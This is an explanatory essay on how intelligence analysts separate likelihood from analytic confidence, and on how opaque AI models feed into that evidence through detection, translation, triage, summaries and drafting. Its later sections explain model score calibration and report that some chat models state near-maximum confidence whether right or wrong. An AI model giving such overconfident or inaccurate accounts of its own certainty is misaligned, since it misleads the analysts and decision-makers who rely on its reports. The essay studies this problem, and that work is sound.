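# Likelihood and analytic confidence when intelligence evidence passes through opaque AI models

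## What are likelihood and confidence, and where do models enter the evidence?

Intelligence analysts write assessments for governments on matters where the evidence is incomplete and where somebody is often trying to hide or falsify it. To show their readers how much doubt remains, they make two statements about an important judgment: how likely it is to be true, and how much confidence they have in the basis for saying so. An assessment of a military site might contain these two sentences:

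> A mobile missile launcher is likely to be present at the site. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

The site and the launcher are invented. The first sentence gives the likelihood, the stated probability that a judgment is true or that an event will occur. The second gives the analytic confidence, a rating (usually high, moderate or low) of how sound and stable the basis for the judgment is. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a launcher at 70%. One has a single blurred satellite picture. The other has pictures from several days, an intercepted phone call and a report from a human source, and these partly conflict. One more photograph would probably move the first analyst's estimate much further than the second's.

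Now suppose the main piece of evidence came from an image model. The model searched the satellite pictures, drew a box around a dark shape beside a shed, and labeled it "launcher" with the number 0.92. The analyst can look at the box but can't find out why the model drew it. It isn't obvious whether the 0.92 should affect her likelihood, her confidence, both or neither. The first step is to check what the official rules require of statements of likelihood and confidence.

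### The US directive

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the United States' intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, analysts should explain the uncertainty in their major judgments, specifically the likelihood of an event and their "confidence in the basis for this judgment".

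To express likelihood, an analyst must choose one of seven terms, each with a range of percentages, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). A second set of terms, from "remote" to "nearly certain", covers the same ranges. No term in either set covers 0% or 100%. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer.

The confidence half is much looser. Confidence "may" rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. That is the whole list, and the word "may" makes even this optional. "High confidence" appears once, as an example of a confidence level, but the directive contains no definition of high, moderate or low and nothing comparable to the seven bands. The wording also drifts. Two sentences after "confidence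 in the basis for this judgment" the phrase has become confidence "in an assessment or judgment", which a reader could easily take as another way of giving a probability. (Whether anyone can really keep the two apart is an old dispute among people who study intelligence.)

ODNI has one rule that guards against this mix-up: a product must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a launcher is likely to be present" breaks the rule. One reader would take "high confidence" to push "likely" up towards "almost certain", another would read it as a comment on the sources, and nothing in the sentence shows which reading is right.

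Analysts should also name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or limited information, gaps in knowledge, or the nature of the issue, and, where appropriate, identify what would change that uncertainty. For the launcher, an analyst might note that the picture is four days old and that a second satellite pass showing the same vehicle would reduce the uncertainty.

Two other standards in the directive apply to models at least as much as the passage on confidence does. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their "underlying sources, data, and methodologies", including accuracy, completeness, possible deception, validation and bias. They must also keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments. A satellite picture is information, and a human specialist's conclusion that it shows a launcher is a judgment. A model's output of "Launcher,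 0.92" is hard to classify because it arrives as data but has the content of a judgment. The model is probably best read as a methodology, in which case the analyst should tell her readers how accurate it is and how it was validated. That is hard to do if she has received only a label and a number.

ICD 203's wording on likelihood and confidence appears unchanged in 2026, and no public list records a revision this year. Two technical amendments since 2015 concern annual training in the standards and the analytic ombuds, an official who handles complaints about biased or politicised analysis. The archived version of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes ICD 203, under a notice that all such policies are "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction", but ODNI no longer updates that page. A July 2026 copy of *Intelligence Community Directives*, a separate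 list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation, gives only the 2015 date for ICD 203. The FAS list also omits the two technical amendments, so it could miss another small change. A rewrite of the confidence passage would be harder to miss, but a review is under way and there is little public record to check.

ODNI issued a separate directive on artificial intelligence, *ICD 505*, in January 2025, but on analytic bias it only refers readers to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance.

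### The UK guidance

The British rules are newer and more explicit about confidence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published on 24 March 2025, sets out two frameworks. The first is the Probability Yardstick from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for analytic standards across the British agencies. Like the US scale, it has seven terms, but their probability ranges differ from the US ones.

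| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
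| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

A 40% chance of a launcher is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The US bands share endpoints, so exactly 80% could be either "likely" or "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, and an even chance has no British term. These differences matter little for a single judgment, but they do matter when somebody proposes to convert a model's number directly into one of these words, because the same number can produce different words in the two countries.

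The second framework is the UK government's Analytical Confidence Rating. Under this framework, probability is about whether a statement is true, and confidence is about "the soundness and stability of the foundations" on which the analysts assessed that probability. This separates the two more clearly than the American framework does. A confidence rating can also show how susceptible a judgment is to change over time, particularly a judgment about the future.

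Analysts assign one of three ratings, high, moderate or low, with the help of an evaluation tool that covers three categories:

- Information Base: the information and sources on which the assessment rests. For the launcher this might be one picture, four days old.
- Analytical Rigour: how the analysts examined that information. Did they consider that the shape might be a decoy, or a fuel truck?
- Complexity and Volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance how fast a situation is changing. A mobile launcher can drive away within the hour.

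The rating comes with a written statement of the specific source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what could raise the confidence. The published guidance does not give the weights used to combine three categories into one rating, so an outsider cannot reproduce the rating.

It is also unclear where an image model belongs in this scheme. Doubts about the model fall under Information Base if its label counts as information, but under Analytical Rigour if running the model counts as a way of examining the picture. An analyst might count the same doubt twice by putting it under both headings, or leave it out by assuming that a colleague has dealt with it under the other heading.

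### What makes a model opaque

A conventional computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. To build a machine-learning model, developers instead collect many examples, called training data, such as satellite pictures on which people have marked the launchers. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs match the markings reasonably well. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. If every launcher in the training data stood on bare desert, the model may have learned to associate launchers with desert, and its developers will not necessarily notice.

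A model is opaque when its user cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output. Inspecting its internals does not help much, because the analyst would find a great deal of arithmetic, none of it labelled with recognizable features such as "long vehicle with a tube on top". She may not have even that access, and then has to work from the output alone.

A model's output often includes a model score, which is the number the model attaches to its own output or the certainty it expresses in words. The 0.92 beside the box is a score, and so is the phrase "almost certainly" in an answer from a language model, a model that learns from text and produces text. Scores are awkward for the doctrine because they look so much like likelihoods, and a language model can even use the vocabulary of ICD 203. The UK government has its analysts use words instead of figures partly because most intelligence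 judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure would look too precise. With a score, the analyst already has a figure, but only testing can show whether 92 of every 100 reports scored 0.92 are right.

### Where a model can stand between the world and the analyst

In *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot observe an enemy's missiles themselves, so they delegate both the observation and its interpretation to an intelligence service. On that description, an analyst who uses a model delegates part of the job a second time. She can do so at several points, and what she can still check herself depends on which point it is.

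The launcher example is a case of object detection. Project Maven, a US defence programme, applied computer vision (software that recognises things in pictures) to operational imagery. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that this changed the economics of such work for military users. An analyst checking a detection normally still has the picture, so she can look at the shape inside the box and disagree, although looking may not settle much if the image is blurred.

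The analyst is worse off with translation, unless she knows the language. The Cipher Brief reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages. If an officer at the site mentions "the long vehicle" in a call and the software translates this as "the launcher", she seems to have a second source that agrees with the image model, but the agreement exists only in the translation.

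Triage means sorting a mass of material so that people see only the part that seems to matter. NSA analysts use the same language tools to triage millions of intercepted communications. Agencies have little choice about this, given how much they collect. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, according to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article also criticizes the US tradecraft standards for dating from a world in which information was scarce and secret. An analyst in that world could hope to read everything she had. Today a model may rank ten thousand pictures and pass on fifty, and the one that shows the shed open and empty may be among the rest. She then has no label or translation to question, because she never sees the picture. Under ICD 203, she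 should consider the quantity and quality of her source material, but she sees only what the model passed on.

Summaries can lose details of the material that does get through. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material, meaning public information such as news and social media, and lets analysts put questions to a chatbot. If three local posts mention a launcher, but one is a rumour and the other two are copies of it, a summary might read "several local accounts report a launcher". That summary invents nothing, but it omits how good the sources are and how many are independent, the two details an analyst would most want when she sets her confidence. She can go back to the posts if she has time, although the summary is meant to spare her that work.

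The last point at which a model can enter is drafting. If a language model writes the key judgment, its draft could include terms such as "likely" and "moderate confidence". The model's output is then a rating of the evidence and no longer part of it. An analyst may well correct the draft, but she would be revising the model's rating instead of forming her own.

One judgment can pass through all five. Unless the analyst told them, readers of the two sentences about the launcher could not tell how much of the evidence behind those sentences, if any, involved a model.

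### The CIA's announcements of April 2026

The CIA also plans to use AI to help with drafting. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, announced the plans on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that works on AI and national security. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency will build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms in the coming years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but the software will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. It will also help with triage and flag trends for people to review. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

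Software could certainly catch a breach of tradecraft standards such as putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But whether "moderate" is the right confidence level for the launcher depends on the evidence, and a correctly formatted paragraph can still give the wrong level.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects last year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts disagree on how much humans contributed to that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". *AI+Intelligence Summit*, published by the event's host, SCSP, calls it "AI-assisted". None of the accounts gives the report's subject,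 the model used, or who set its likelihoods and confidence levels, if it had any. We can safely conclude only that a model wrote a substantial part of it.

How much human review such products get also seems to vary. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop so that analysts can experiment without exposing policymakers to unrefined output. The Cipher Brief, however, reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The tools are spreading without agreement on how much review their output needs. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that by 8 September Ellis was telling a conference that the CIA is already giving its officers advanced models.

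He has also said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite the models' output. The Cipher Brief includes this question among the resulting practical problems of tradecraft: "What level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights?"

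## Can confidence be separated from likelihood at all?

ODNI tells analysts to keep confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, which makes sense only if the two are distinct. American intelligence officers have disagreed for decades about whether they are. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (NIU), which teaches US intelligence officers, give a useful public account of the dispute in a paper with information up to April 2019, which ODNI (2024) released in a freedom-of-information case. They want the agencies to seriously consider refining or replacing confidence levels, partly because the same factors seem to matter for both statements. An analyst with excellent sources will tend to be surer of her judgment and also rate its basis more highly, which raises the question of what a separate confidence statement adds.

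### How confidence levels arose

In the 1950s "confidence" meant something close to a margin of error. A 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics proposed recasting each estimate to show the relative degree of confidence in it. A margin of error is reasonable for tons of steel, but it is harder to define for a judgment like "Moscow will probably not attack". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, did not discuss confidence in his famous 1964 essay on what words like "probable" should mean.

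The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later tried to state both likelihood and confidence explicitly. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to Pentagon officials who complained that they couldn't tell how reliable their intelligence was. From January 1976, DIA analysts gave selected judgments a percentage for the probability that the judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The agency then asked 750 readers whether this was useful. Only 128 replied, and they may not represent the rest. A majority liked the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. In July, DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main product lines and dropped the letters.

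The percentages stayed in use until at least August 1977. By then their sponsors had left office, some analysts worried about false precision, and one analyst recalled that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgments came true. According to the NIU paper, later DIA products noted that analysts had factored their confidence in the evidence into the number. A reader cannot separate confidence from likelihood in such a number, because 60% might mean that good evidence points to 60%, or that poor evidence points to 80% and the analyst marked it down.

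Confusion between the two ideas continued after that. In 1984 a committee on Soviet weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table" that in fact matched likelihood words to ranges of probability. In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, in which they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but did not explain the phrase. In their 2018 article *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser point out that it could have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that. They also cite Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, who considered the wrong conclusion a smaller mistake than the analysts' failure to ask rigorously how confident they were.

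Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring the agencies' products to "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments", which left unclear whether uncertainty and confidence were different things. Soon afterwards, National Intelligence Estimates began to include a text box defining confidence levels. High confidence generally meant high-quality information, or an issue that allowed a solid judgment, and low confidence meant questionable or fragmented information. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to state and explain their level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

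The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained the difference between likelihood and confidence in its opening pages, but its key judgments did not keep the two separate. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) counted 19 uses of "confidence" in those judgments to convey how probable something was. They found no prediction for which the estimate gave both a probability and a confidence level.

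Senior readers grew frustrated, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance requiring National Intelligence Council products and material for the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. ODNI wrote the rule into the January 2015 revision of ICD 203. Cardillo described confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, reflecting mainly trust in the sources. "Conviction" is an unfortunate word, since it too sounds like a probability. The dispute continued after the revision, and agencies were still issuing new notes on the subject in December 2018.

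The NIU paper gives the agencies four options. They could reinforce confidence levels by testing and then adopting one clear definition for all agencies, which might reduce what seems to be a habit of choosing "moderate" by default. They could also refine the levels by rebuilding the concept behind them, replace them with something else, or do nothing. The authors ask readers to choose, but they suspect that better guidance would fail because it assumes the concept is sound. They also list artificial intelligence among the reasons for a fresh look, since it offers new ways to calculate and convey uncertainty, although any calculation of confidence would first need a definition of it.

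### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes had drawn a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the argument for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight because the argument then rests on more evidence. If a second satellite pass shows the shed standing open and empty, a launcher becomes less probable, but the judgment about it gains weight. Keynes was unsure how much practical difference weight should make.

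A small calculation shows how confidence can be separated from likelihood. Suppose two analysts each look for past sites that resemble the one with the shed, where later checks established whether a launcher was there. The first finds 10 such sites, 7 of them with launchers, and the second finds 100, 70 of them with launchers, so both put the chance at 70%. Each then learns of five more comparable sites, none of which had a launcher.

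| | Before | After five contrary cases |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 7 of 10 = 70% | 7 of 15 = 47% |
| Second analyst | 70 of 100 = 70% | 70 of 105 = 67% |

On the American scale, the first analyst has moved from "likely" to "roughly even chance", while the second is still at "likely". In general, an estimate *p* from *n* cases falls to *p* × *n*/(*n* + *m*) after *m* contrary cases. The calculation uses only the case counts, so an analyst who started with her own view would get somewhat different numbers.

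This answers part of the NIU paper's objection. The objection is right that both statements are based on the same evidence, but here the likelihood depends on the proportion of launchers and the confidence depends on the number of cases.

We can also express this difference by assigning probabilities to probabilities. The true share of launchers among such sites might be 60% or 80%, and each analyst can say how plausible she finds each possible value. Under a beta distribution, the standard formula for counts like these, both analysts' beliefs center on 70%, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from the center) is about 14 percentage points for the first analyst and 5 for the second. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this second-order uncertainty.

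Intelligence questions rarely come with ten comparable cases, let alone a hundred, and analysts must use judgment to decide which cases are comparable. Still, the example shows that confidence can vary while likelihood stays the same, though it is less clear that confidence is a single property.

### Three meanings of confidence

The 2018 article by Friedman and Zeckhauser separates three.

Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which a judgment rests on knowledge of the case instead of the analyst's prior assumptions. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because she has never looked at the race. Only the first estimate is reliable in this sense. Reliability can also stay the same while the probability changes. The chances of drawing a black card (one in two) and an ace (one in thirteen) from a well-shuffled deck are equally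 well founded.

The second meaning, range of reasonable opinion, is how widely plausible estimates vary. When Barack Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and Morell said 60%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after recent successes, while his experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. If the president had been given only an average, he would not have learned why the estimates differed.

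Responsiveness to new information is how much an analyst expects further work to change her estimate, given the time and resources she has. The less change she expects, the more confident she is in this sense. Between autumn 2010 and spring 2011, intelligence officers tried several ways of identifying the people in the compound. None succeeded, and by spring they had run out of feasible ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed over those months, and that this change decided the matter for Obama.

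Under that last meaning, confidence can rise because the analyst has run out of ways to learn more. When Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote, the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 was largely a matter of speculation, but more study would not have moved the estimate much, so it deserved high confidence in this sense. In the launcher example, if the analyst has one blurred picture and there will be no further satellite pass before the commander must decide, the evidence is unreliable but the estimate is stable. "Low confidence" and "high confidence" would both be defensible, and "moderate" would tell the commander very little. The British formula, "soundness and stability", combines both meanings in one rating.

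### Can "almost certainly" go with "low confidence"?

The NIU paper uses two invented countries to show that confidence and likelihood are "separate but not separable". It accepts "probably" with moderate confidence, but calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with low confidence, as in "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment".

There is a good argument that "almost certainly" leaves little room for low confidence, if low confidence means that the estimate could easily fall sharply. An analyst who expects her estimate to fall should lower it now, so the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probability, must average to the one she holds today. If she starts at 95%, the bottom of the American "almost certain" band, the chance that new information brings her down to 50% is at most 10%, and it is that high only if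 she otherwise rises to 100% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 95). If she starts at 70%, the chance could be as high as 60%.

The argument doesn't work for reliability. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a doctor who tells a patient that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease, simply because the disease is rare. The doctor has run no tests. Her probability is extreme and may be perfectly correct, yet she has no evidence about this patient. The NIU example can be turned round in the same way:

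> Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. Our confidence is low, because we have no sources in Sylvania.

This makes sense because countries don't invade their neighbors on most days, and the reader would want to know that nobody has looked. The original sentence sounds absurd because it predicts a rare event. To reach 95% from such a low starting rate, the analyst would need strong, specific evidence, and then her confidence should not be low. So the NIU argument is roughly right about surprising judgments but wrong about unsurprising ones. For example, if someone picked a farm at random, an analyst could say "There is almost certainly no launcher at this farm" with almost no evidence.

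In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed George W. Bush on reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden later said he had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel, so he gave Bush that judgment with low confidence. Bush answered that his policy on preemptive strikes required an imminent threat, and declined to attack.

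Friedman and Zeckhauser read this as high certainty without reliable evidence. But elsewhere in the article they write that the evidence on al-Kibar was more reliable than the evidence on bin Laden's compound. Perhaps the evidence for a reactor was good and the evidence for the wider programme was missing. Hayden would then have had two judgments, each with its own likelihood and confidence. Because the case can be read this way, the doctor is a cleaner counterexample.

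Evidence can also be thin only in quantity. One sharp photograph of a launcher beside the shed may justify "almost certainly" even without base rates, and "low confidence" would be the wrong label for it. The number of sources is a proxy, as Friedman and Zeckhauser argue, and a single decisive source can be enough.

Analysts are sometimes too sure, though scholars disagree about how common this is. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, notes that political psychologists often call such officials overconfident, while others argue that their professional culture makes them too cautious. Some older evidence comes from a student's thesis, reported in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, that compared forty years of National Intelligence Estimates with what happened. Statements with words of probability were accurate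 about 75% of the time, and statements with words of certainty about 50%. This summary is second-hand, and the two kinds of statement may have dealt with questions of different difficulty, but it is still a reason to be careful about inferring strong evidence from words of certainty.

### Do decision-makers use the distinction?

For their 2018 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this on 223 national security professionals at the National War College, a US school for mid-career officers and officials, in August 2016. Each participant read one scenario about a hostage rescue, one about a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and one about restricting flights after a reported plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points, so the chance that the hostages were in the compound, for instance, was either 60% or 75%. They also varied whether the analysts in the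 scenarios had little or much reliable evidence, whether those analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated four statements on 7-point scales.

The supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the size of each effect in points on those scales:

| Change in the scenario | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend publicly |
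|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Much reliable evidence instead of little | +0.25 (n.s.) | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement instead of significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Estimate unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.14 (n.s.) |

"n.s." means that the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the +0.25 for reliable evidence came close. The effects of the three kinds of confidence on approval add up to 0.91 points, slightly more than the effect of the 15 extra points of probability. The pattern is sensible, since whether the estimate could still change mattered most for the choice between acting and gathering more information, and hardly at all for the ethics. Two of the significant results are fragile and fall just short of significance under a different statistical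 model.

A more important limit for this question is that participants did not rate how likely they now thought it was that the hostages were there. Some may have read "little reliable evidence" as a hint that 75% was too high and mentally lowered the probability. Their approval would then have fallen because of likelihood rather than confidence. They also read a full clause on each kind of confidence, whereas a real product might offer only the word "moderate". Duke (2023) warns in *Probability and confidence* that decision-makers may misinterpret how verbal probabilities and confidence levels relate.

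In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether untrained people can produce such ratings. They recruited 1,000 people online in June 2016. Each person answered ten political questions, such as whether Britain would formally leave the European Union by the end of the year, by giving a probability and rating each kind of confidence on a 5-point scale. The three ratings were identical in only 17% of the answers, and in 25% at least two of them differed by three or more points. The differences were partly systematic, because their pattern depended on the question. For example, people thought they had unusually little reliable information on whether the United States would capture or kill al-Qaeda's leader.

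Likelihood and confidence were somewhat related. In the supplement's analysis, a forecast of 0% or 100% was rated about one point higher on reliability than a forecast of 50%, with the other ratings held equal. The NIU authors have described a real tendency, but it leaves a lot of variation unexplained. These results show that people meant different things by the ratings, not that the ratings were accurate.

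### When only the probability matters

A skeptic can accept all of this and still ask why a decision-maker should care about confidence. Suppose a commander must make a one-time decision today about whether to strike the shed. The expected value of a strike is *p* × (the value of hitting a launcher) + (1 − *p*) × (the value of hitting an empty shed). If *p* is 70%, the expected value is the same whether that figure came from 10 cases or 100. It is also the same if she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, because the average is still 70%.

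Many people don't choose this way. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for red or for black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each need a probability below 50%, and the two must add up to 100%.

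Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that most decision theorists regard this aversion to ambiguity as misguided. They defend reliability on ethical grounds, noting that many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete justification. Criminal courts exclude hearsay for a similar reason, even when the defendant seems likely to be guilty. This principle seems right for a missile strike, but it is about what justifies harm, and a skeptic who cares only about expected results can reject it.

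The skeptic's argument is weaker when the commander can wait. Suppose she will strike only if the chance of a launcher is at least 60%, and a day's delay would bring in five more comparable cases. The estimate from 100 cases cannot fall below 67%, so the delay cannot change her decision. The estimate from 10 cases drops below 60% if no more than one of the five sites had a launcher, which has about a 6% chance of happening under the same beta distribution. That chance of changing her decision may or may not justify waiting a day, since the launcher could drive away. Bush had time at al-Kibar because analysts thought the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material.

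A new, independent photograph of the shed would move both estimates equally, since both start at 70% and neither set of comparable cases includes this site. More cases of the same kind would change the second analyst's 70% very little, but direct evidence could still change it substantially. A commander with only one satellite pass available needs to know this, and she can't learn it from the words "high confidence" alone.

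Confidence also matters when several decisions depend on one estimate. Suppose she plans strikes on two similar sites and uses 70% for each. If that figure is solid and the sites are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both are empty is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the right figure for both is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the chance rises to 13%, the average of 25% and 1%. The estimate for each site is still 70%, but she has more reason to hedge, perhaps by striking one site first and holding back the rest of her missiles. If a single image model supplied the 70% for a hundred sheds, an error in that figure would affect her plans for all of them.

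## What does a model's own certainty measure?

A commander who took the figures for a hundred sheds from one image model would be treating its scores as probabilities. The scores would look like probabilities even if they were badly wrong, because the last step of the model's arithmetic puts each score between 0 and 1 and often makes the scores for one object add up to 1.

### From internal values to a score

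A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Suppose one has three categories for the shape beside the shed: launcher, fuel truck and other. It first calculates an internal value (a "logit") for each category, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax then turns the three values into scores:

> score of category *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃))

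Here *z*ₖ is the internal value for category *k*, and exp(*z*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *z*. Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1.

| Category | Internal value *z* | exp(*z*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.92 |
| Fuel truck | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Other | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 59.25 | 1.00 |

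This calculation does not include how often the model has been right. Doubling all three internal values would raise the launcher's score to 0.996 and halving them would lower it to 0.71, but the label would still be "launcher" in both cases.

Training determines the size of the internal values. For each training picture, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the score the model gave the correct category, so a score of 0.92 gives a penalty of 0.083 and a score of 0.996 gives a penalty of 0.004. Even after the model gets nearly every training picture right, training can reduce the penalty further by enlarging the internal values. This also raises the score the model gives its chosen category on new pictures, including the ones it gets wrong.

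Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed roughly this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, although they did not claim to have proved the cause. The average score of a small, older image classifier closely matched its accuracy. A much larger network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the internal values by one number chosen using a separate set of labeled cases. Dividing by 2 gives the 0.71 above. The correction worked well on most of their datasets, and it does not change which category scores highest.

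### How to measure calibration

To find out what a score of 0.92 is worth, someone has to compare scores with outcomes. Suppose an agency has 200 earlier reports of launchers from the model and later established which of them were right. It sorts them by score:

| Scores | Reports | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 40 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
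| 0.70–0.90 | 60 | 0.80 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of reports in each group:

> ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115

On average, the scores are off by 11.5 percentage points. The launcher, at 0.92, belongs to the top group, where the average score was 0.95 but only 80% of the reports were right. The 80% is an estimate from 100 reports, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

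The ECE depends on where the groups begin and end, and scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low within a group. It also does not measure whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, states. In the example, 144 of the 200 reports were right, so a model that gave every report a score of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its scores to decide which reports to check.

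Researchers therefore report other measures too. One is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than a coin toss). Another is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a lower result is better. If every report in the example had its group's average score, the model's Brier score would be 0.207, against 0.202 for the model that always gives 0.72. The example model ranks its reports usefully, but its scores are too high, which more than cancels the benefit.

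### Three signals from a language model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each one using a softmax, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. An analyst who asks whether the "long vehicle" in an intercepted call is a launcher can get at least three different numbers for the model's certainty in the same answer.

She could look up the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or the letter B, this works much like the image model's score. But the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability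 from the older GPT-3.5 were right 55% of the time. The probability of a full sentence also depends on its phrasing. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.60, even if the sentence is true. Companies selling access to the leading models often do not reveal these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

She could also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, perhaps "90%", is more generated text and need not match the word probabilities. With small models, it may carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-style models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

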